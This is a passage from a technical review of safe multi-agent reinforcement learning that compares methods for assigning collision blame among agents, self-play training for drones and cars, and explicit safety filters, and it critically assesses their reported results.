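In the navigation task, four agents passed through two gaps and had to stay within radio range of one another as a group. Equal blame failed in the opposite way here. About half of its teams reached the goal, but almost all of them lost contact on the way. SafeDiSTL's teams stayed in contact in 54.7% of episodes.

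Attribution did not outperform equal blame in the traffic task, where six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared city centre with an occupancy limit. SafeDiSTL completed far more trips than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but equal blame with fixed steps completed still more, and both kept the centre within its limit almost all the time. Changing the cost formula had a larger effect. When equal blame used a cost for every step over the limit, completed trips fell from 78.6% of MAPPO's total to 38.8%.

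The choice of multiplier update made a large difference under equal blame, but the appendix includes no test of SafeDiSTL with Adam. In the traffic task, the equal-blame version with Adam spent as much time over the limit as MAPPO did. Different tuning might therefore narrow the gap in the other tasks. None of the three tasks used collisions between agents as the shared constraint, so the equal split of blame between two colliding robots remains untested.

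### Blame for avoidable risk

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, treat blame as risk that an agent could have avoided by acting more safely. Their method trains automated cars to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. For each automated car, it does the following during training:

1. It considers five actions, which are to change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or keep going. For each one, a generative model produces eight possible futures for every automated car over the next five steps.
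2. A second model predicts the cost of each future. The average of the worst two is the tail risk, which makes rare but serious outcomes count.
3. The method constructs a safer reference policy by taking the car's current policy and reducing the probability of each action according to its tail risk.
4. The car's blame is the amount by which the risk of its actual action exceeds the average risk under the reference policy, or zero if it doesn't.

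Step 4 compares the risks for each affected car separately before adding them up, so a driver can't offset the danger to one car by making another safer. The method then averages the blame over the episode.

If $\rho(a)$ is the tail risk of action $a$, the reference policy is

$$\pi^{\text{safe}}(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,e^{-\beta\rho(a)}$$

where $\beta$, set to 1 in the experiments, determines how strongly the reference policy avoids risk. Suppose a car speeds up or slows down with equal probability, and the tail risks are 2 and 0. The reference policy speeds up only 12% of the time, for an average risk of 0.24. A car that speeds up therefore gets a blame of 1.76, and one that slows down gets none. If both actions had a risk of 2, the blame would be 0 either way, because the car had no safer choice.

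The reference policy stays close to the car's current policy, so a reckless car can receive little blame. If the car speeds up 99% of the time, the reference policy still does so 93% of the time, and its average risk is 1.86. The blame for speeding up is then only 0.14, although the action is as dangerous as before. COMA has the same weakness. A larger $\beta$ would reduce the problem by moving the reference policy further towards the safest action.

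CARGO uses blame to decide how much each car must change. It first looks for a policy update that improves the reward and accepts it if every car's estimated cost stays below the limit with some room to spare. Otherwise, it looks for the closest policy that meets the cost limits and also lowers each car's predicted risk by a required amount. With blame $\chi$ and the settings in the paper, that amount is

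$$\frac{2\chi}{\chi+1}$$

A car with no blame doesn't have to lower its risk any further, a car with a blame of 1 has to lower it by 1, and a car with a blame of 3 has to lower it by 1.5. The method caps each requirement at half of what one update could achieve for that car, since two cars may not be able to make their largest corrections together. If no policy meets all the requirements, the method weakens them in stages and then drops them. If it still can't find a policy within the cost limits, it keeps the old one.

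A separate reward encourages cars to help one another. The method estimates a car's influence, which is how much its action changed the probability of another car's next action. It then multiplies this influence by the benefit of that next action to the team. For example, if slowing down doubles the probability that another car merges, the influence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the merge is worth 2 to the team, the car that slowed down gets a bonus of about 1.4. If the merge is worth −2 instead, that car loses the same amount.

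### Results at a simulated merge

Teng and colleagues tested CARGO with two or three automated cars in light traffic and four or five in dense traffic, alongside equal numbers of simulated human drivers. They counted an episode as a success if every car on the ramp merged and nobody crashed. In dense traffic, CARGO succeeded in 31.00% of episodes. The most successful baseline, a conventional planner, succeeded in 18.67% and crashed in 45%.

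About 64% of CARGO's dense episodes ended with neither a crash nor a complete merge, so the 4.67% crash rate alone would make the policy look much better than it was. The success rate also depends on parts of CARGO unrelated to blame, and versions without some of these parts help separate their effects. Each cell gives the success rate, then the crash rate.

| Version | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
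|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARGO | 88.0% / 2.0% | 50.7% / 2.7% | 31.0% / 4.7% |
| Equal blame | 59.3% / 7.0% | 49.7% / 5.3% | 13.0% / 6.7% |
| No blame and no preventive corrections | 86.0% / 7.7% | 44.3% / 6.7% | 11.0% / 14.3% |
| No reward for helping others | 68.0% / 9.7% | 41.3% / 9.7% | 2.3% / 19.3% |
| Best baseline on each measure | 83.3% / 2.3% | 48.3% / 5.7% | 18.7% / 10.7% |

Individual blame more than doubled the success rate in dense traffic but barely changed it in medium traffic. Crash rates fell in all three settings, though the crash counts are small. Over 300 test episodes, rates of 4.7% and 6.7% correspond to 14 and 20 crashes.

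Equal blame mainly made the cars slow. In dense traffic, they averaged 13.9 metres per second with equal blame and 22.0 with individual blame. In light traffic, equal blame gave a much lower success rate than removing both blame and the corrections. Training every car to be more careful seems to have reduced the team's progress more than it improved safety, as it did with the package and a single obstacle.

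In dense traffic, the reward for helping others had an even larger effect than individual blame. Without this reward, the success rate fell to 2.3% and the crash rate rose to 19.3%. When a car prevents a crash by making room for another, the data contains no crash to analyze, so a method that only assigns blame may overlook that car's contribution.

Better results after training don't prove that the blame was accurate. Teng and colleagues say they test whether CARGO identifies the agent responsible for a risk, but they report no result. They do report a test of a preliminary step, inferring which cars influence which others. In this test, the second of three cars sometimes copied the first, and the third sometimes copied the second. All three also often followed the same hidden preference, so their actions could match without any influence between them.

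When each copying car copied 20% of the time, CARGO found both real influences and almost never reported a false one. At 10%, it still found them in more than 90% of cases, but it also falsely reported that the first car directly influenced the third in 68% of cases and that the third influenced the second in 57%. Blame for endangering another car depends on the reported influences, so a false one can turn errors in the predicted risks into blame for a car that had no effect.

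### Cause and the cheapest correction

The agent that caused a danger is not always the one that should change its behaviour. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots approaching a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect a package. Either can give way, but the team loses less if the empty robot does, whichever robot created the conflict.

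Their method, LiRA, therefore doesn't measure blame at all. It gives agent $i$ a share $\rho_i$ of the penalty for the team's cost $c$, so that its training reward becomes

$$r_i-N\lambda\rho_i c$$

With two robots, a multiplier $\lambda$ of 2 and a cost of 1, equal shares of blame give each robot a penalty of 2, while shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give penalties of 3.2 and 0.8. Giving each agent its own multiplier doesn't necessarily divide the penalty unequally. In one of the experiments, the multipliers started equal and the same team cost updated them all, so they stayed equal throughout training.

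LiRA chooses the shares by copying the current state of training and running several short trials. It uses these to estimate how a change in the shares would affect the team's total reward after a few updates. It then adjusts the shares, discards the copies and continues training the real agents with the new shares.

Cao and colleagues tested this on four simulated cars with a limit of one safety event per thousand steps. LiRA averaged 0.890 events, compared with 1.017 for equal shares, and raised the total reward from 49.72 to 64.26. Across the six training runs, the standard deviation of the event rate was 0.407 for LiRA and 0.343 for equal shares, so the difference in safety could easily be chance.

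The method was also sensitive to its settings in a task where buildings shared an electricity limit. Equal shares gave a lower total reward than the chosen settings, but a higher one than three of the six alternatives. Each agent's share is also the same in every situation, so if the two robots later swap roles, the one that takes over the urgent package would still receive the larger penalty.

Ignoring the cause is easiest to defend when one company owns all the robots and cares only about the total. If two companies shared the corridor, each would gain by exaggerating the harm of delaying its own robot. A robot could also drive recklessly and leave the other to compensate. Blame for avoidable risk gives the reckless robot an incentive to change, even if the other could have given way more easily.

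### Errors, computing time and missing tests

The accuracy of SafeDiSTL's shares depends on its model of how actions move the agents and the package. The method needs smooth equations of motion, which are hard to obtain when objects bump and slide against one another. The shares also depend on how the designer describes an action. If one robot's acceleration is in centimetres per second squared and another's is in metres per second squared, the first robot's sensitivity would be 100 times smaller for the same physical influence, because one unit is a smaller change in acceleration.

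*SafeDiSTL* suggests estimating the sensitivities from extra simulations when the equations aren't smooth. Changing one value at a time would require up to 3,000 extra partial simulations per training episode in the transport task, which has three agents, two action values per agent and 500 steps. The paper gave all methods the same number of simulation steps, but that count doesn't include the extra work of differentiating through each episode.

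CARGO needs no equations of motion, but it has to learn two models and use both to evaluate hypothetical futures. With five automated cars, it generates 1,000 possible futures for each decision it assesses, and each future takes ten passes through a network. Predicting further ahead would detect more delayed dangers but would also let errors accumulate. Neither method needs these calculations after training.

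Both papers compare individual blame only with equal blame or with methods that assign none. Neither trains the same agents with leave-one-out or Shapley blame, so the experiments don't show which measure is best for learning. All the results come from simulation. In CARGO's tests, the simulated human drivers followed standard formulas with 5% random variation, and SafeDiSTL's agents moved under simplified physics.

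## Avoidance learned from other agents, and how far it transfers

A car trained among formula-driven traffic like CARGO's may learn to avoid only drivers of that kind. In self-play, an agent trains against current or older copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does, and training produces encounters that no designer scripted. League training adds opponents with other styles.

The argument for this approach is that practising against reckless, clumsy and skilled opponents forces an agent to learn avoidance that works with all of them. The designer doesn't need a model for a shield or a barrier function. Geles and colleagues argue strongly for this approach, using evidence from drone racing to claim that robots will learn to coexist safely through demanding interaction with one another, not through isolated safety constraints.

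### A league of racing drones

Geles and colleagues trained one learner at a time in simulated races between four drones. Its opponents came from two sources:

1. With a probability of 75%, they were older versions of the learner, saved every 100 training iterations. Recent versions appeared more often, but early ones stayed in use so that the learner didn't forget how to handle weaker flying.
2. Otherwise, they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four had learned to fly alone and ignored everyone else. The other 16 were snapshots of four agents that had trained together.

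At first, the opponents were invisible and the learner could fly through them, so it could learn to fly fast before it had to avoid anyone. The whole run took about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

The learner's reward at each step was the distance gained towards the next gate, plus a small bonus for its position in the race, minus a small penalty for turning fast and a penalty for flying too close to another drone. If the nearest drone is $d$ metres away and the learner flies at $v$ metres per second, the proximity penalty is

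$$(0.01\,v+1)\,e^{-7(d-0.1)/0.1}\qquad\text{for } d<0.2$$

At 15 metres per second, this penalty is 1.15 at 10 centimetres, the distance at which the simulator counts a collision, but only about 0.03 at 15 centimetres. A collision with another drone adds a further penalty of 1 plus 0.01 times the impact speed, and ends the episode nine times in ten.

The drones had no cost limit or safety filter, but their reward discouraged collisions in three ways. Ending the episode is a larger deterrent than the collision penalty of 1.15. At 15 metres per second and 50 steps per second, a drone gains up to 0.3 per step for progress. With the paper's discount factor of 0.985, the future progress it loses by crashing is worth up to $0.3/0.015=20$.

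### The reported 50% reduction

Geles and colleagues compared the league with three other training methods. They ran 64,000 four-drone races between policies from all the methods, and separate races in which each policy flew against copies of itself.

| Training | Average lap in mixed races | Result among four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without seeing opponents | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
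| Four agents learning together | 5.02 s | About 60% of the race completed |
| Against the learner's own history | 5.06 s | About 90% completed |
| League | 4.96 s | About 90% completed |

In the mixed races, drones trained against their own history completed about 80% of the course, and league drones completed the most. The league drones were only 0.03 seconds per lap slower than the drones trained alone.

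The reported 50% reduction in collisions comes from the races between copies. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the crash rate was 77.99% for policies trained alone and 23.30% for league policies, a drop of 54.7 percentage points, or 70% in relative terms. These rates include crashes into gates and walls, although most crashes involved another drone. A 23% crash rate would still be unacceptable in a warehouse.

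The baseline was also easy to beat. Its drones were trained alone and couldn't see their opponents, and identical copies chose the same racing line, so they collided at the first gate.

The design does not separate the effect of self-play from that of the reward. Unlike the baseline, the league drones trained with opponents, had information about where those opponents were, and were penalized for approaching or hitting them. Any of the three could account for much of the difference.

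The comparison among the methods that trained with opponents is more informative, because all of them could see other drones and Geles and colleagues describe no difference in their rewards. When four copies of the same agent flew together, the completion rate rose from about 60% for agents that had learned together to about 90% for those that had trained against a range of past opponents. This is good evidence that training against varied opponents helps once the reward penalises collisions.

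Geles and colleagues penalized collisions in every version they trained with opponents, so their results don't show that variety can replace the penalties. They varied one coefficient, which scales the speed-dependent part of both penalties, and higher values made the drones safer but slower. Even with that coefficient at zero, a collision would still incur a penalty of 1. They didn't test a cost limit, a shield or a barrier function.

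In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) used a design that can separate the two effects. They trained drones alone and in pairs, and tried each with a reward for continuous progress and with a sparse reward. The sparse reward gave 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for completing a lap first. They report that competition with the sparse reward beat solo training with the progress reward, particularly on tracks with obstacles, and transferred more reliably to real drones. But even the sparse reward subtracted 2 for a crash, so this experiment doesn't test learning without a penalty either.

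### Races against a human champion

Geles and colleagues then flew the league policy on real drones without further training. In races between two or three autonomous drones, every drone finished. In races between four, the drones completed 90.87% of the course on average.

The autonomous drones also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the autonomous drone finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53.33% of the course on average. In four races with three autonomous drones, the drones completed 91.67% of the course on average and Schaepper completed 58.33%.

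Completion rates don't measure how often drones collide. In one duel, the two drones touched in mid-air, yet the autonomous drones' completion was still 100%. Schaepper's low completion figures are also weak evidence of how well he avoided other drones, because he took risks to catch up and often hit a gate or lost control. He flew by onboard video, while a motion-capture system gave the autonomous drones the position of every drone.

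The pilot and an autonomous drone made contact once in nine races, which is compatible with a true contact rate of up to about 43% per race at the 95% confidence level. The races show that the policy can fly with a person it never trained with, but they give very little evidence of how safely it does so.

### Conventions that strangers don't share

The four drones that learned together almost never collided with one another, because each had settled on its own racing line. When one of them raced copies of itself, several drones tried to fly the same line and often collided, so the convention they had learned worked only with their original partners.

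Gigaflow, a large self-play driving system from 2025, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. But Gigaflow's figure comes from simulated traffic controlled by its own policy, so it doesn't show that the system would be safer than a human driver in human traffic.

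Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*) trained a similar but much smaller system on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, although the side road had a stop line. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one case. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has right of way, which a human driver on either road would expect them to know.

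Their policy also relied on other cars to cooperate. In tests among rule-based cars, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. It and the oncoming car braked in time, but neither then made room, so they stayed deadlocked.

The training data show that a careful driver can do little alone to prevent a collision. Each simulated car had a collision penalty drawn at random between 0 and 1. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. When one car had a penalty that low, the other car's penalty made little difference.

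*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-play driving policy in familiar and unfamiliar traffic. The policy almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed a standard rule-based model. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not steadily reduce this gap.

They then combined the policy with a rule-based planner. The planner proposes 15 trajectories, predicts where other cars will be if they hold their current velocity, and rejects any trajectory that leads to a collision. If it rejects all 15, the learned policy takes over, and the system checks its preferred actions in a similar way.

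| Test | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, mostly routine driving: no-collision score | 91.5 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| interPlan, 80 difficult interactions: no-collision score | 90.0 | 91.3 | 97.5 |

In routine driving, the explicit checks accounted for nearly all of the improvement over self-play alone. In difficult interactions, combining the checks with self-play worked clearly better than using either alone. The checks can't guarantee that a car avoids collisions, since other cars may brake or turn, but these results suggest that self-play doesn't make them unnecessary.

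Self-play doesn't always help, even when the partners stay the same. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car in mixed traffic with training a policy that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The two performed about equally well on average, although the self-play version received twice as many updates.

### Half an hour of human driving

One remedy is to keep the learned conventions close to human ones. *SPACeR* (2025) does this with a large model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use much less data. They train a network to copy recorded drivers, then freeze it. During self-play, the new policy earns 1 for reaching its goal, loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and receives a penalty when its action probabilities differ from those of the frozen network.

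They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenarios, both among copies and among replayed recordings of human traffic.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed humans | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Off the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| With 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
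| With 30 hours of human data | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the cars left the road more often, so the share of scenarios completed safely rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%. With 30 hours of data, it reached 97.6%.

The replayed drivers couldn't react and would drive into a stationary car if the road had been empty for the original driver, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. The test shows whether a policy fits in with recorded human driving, but not whether the policy and a person could settle who goes first.

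### Larger teams and changing links

The drone league trained with four drones. With eight copies of the trained policy flying together, the completion rate fell to 56%, which was still better than the other methods. Avoidance learned in a small group therefore transferred only partly to a denser one.

In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained wheeled robots whose policies use information from any robot within communication range. Before a robot moves, a filter predicts its next position and uses laser readings to check whether the space is free. If it isn't, the filter searches a short list of alternative speeds and turns.

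With the filter, the robots never collided in 100 trials at each of three settings for how close they had to get to their goals. Without it, they collided in 31%, 32% and 45% of trials, even though their reward penalised collisions. Of these comparisons, this one most clearly favours an explicit check.

As Xiao and colleagues increased the team from five robots to eight, the collision rate stayed at zero but the success rate fell from 88% to 68%. All the failures were timeouts. Robots that had arrived blocked the space around the goals, and the filter kept the others out. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they trained separately for each team size, so the experiment may not test transfer to larger teams.

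Despite its claimed guarantee, the filter may also fail to prevent some collisions. It checks a robot's predicted position against the current laser readings, so another robot may move into the free space before the first one gets there. The laser covers only the half-circle in front of the robot.

The communication links in these experiments changed only because robots moved in and out of range. Xiao and colleagues did not drop or delay messages between nearby robots, where a lost message would matter most. Interference can also be deliberate. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) examines how vulnerable safe multi-agent policies are to attack.

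### How much a clean record proves

Xiao and colleagues' three settings add up to 300 trials without a collision. Suppose the trials were independent and each had the same collision probability $p$. The chance of seeing no collisions would be $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the largest $p$ that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% confidence level, we set this equal to 0.05:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

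A policy that collides once in every 100 episodes would still pass such a test about 5% of the time. A warehouse that ran 1,000 similar episodes a day could then have ten collisions a day, even though the policy had none in the test.

After $n$ episodes without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that collisions happen less than once in 100,000 episodes therefore takes about 300,000 episodes without a collision, or about 474,000 if one occurs. Showing that a car crashes less than once per 800,000 kilometres would take about 2.4 million kilometres without a crash.

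Simulators can easily produce that much experience, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world and the partners in it. The 64,000 mixed drone races, for example, used 1,000 line-ups drawn from 20 policies. Running each line-up from more starting positions would measure those encounters more precisely, but it would reveal almost nothing about encounters with a drone that flies in a different style. A guarantee from a shield or a barrier function depends on assumptions about the other agents rather than on the number of episodes, and an unfamiliar partner may break those assumptions.
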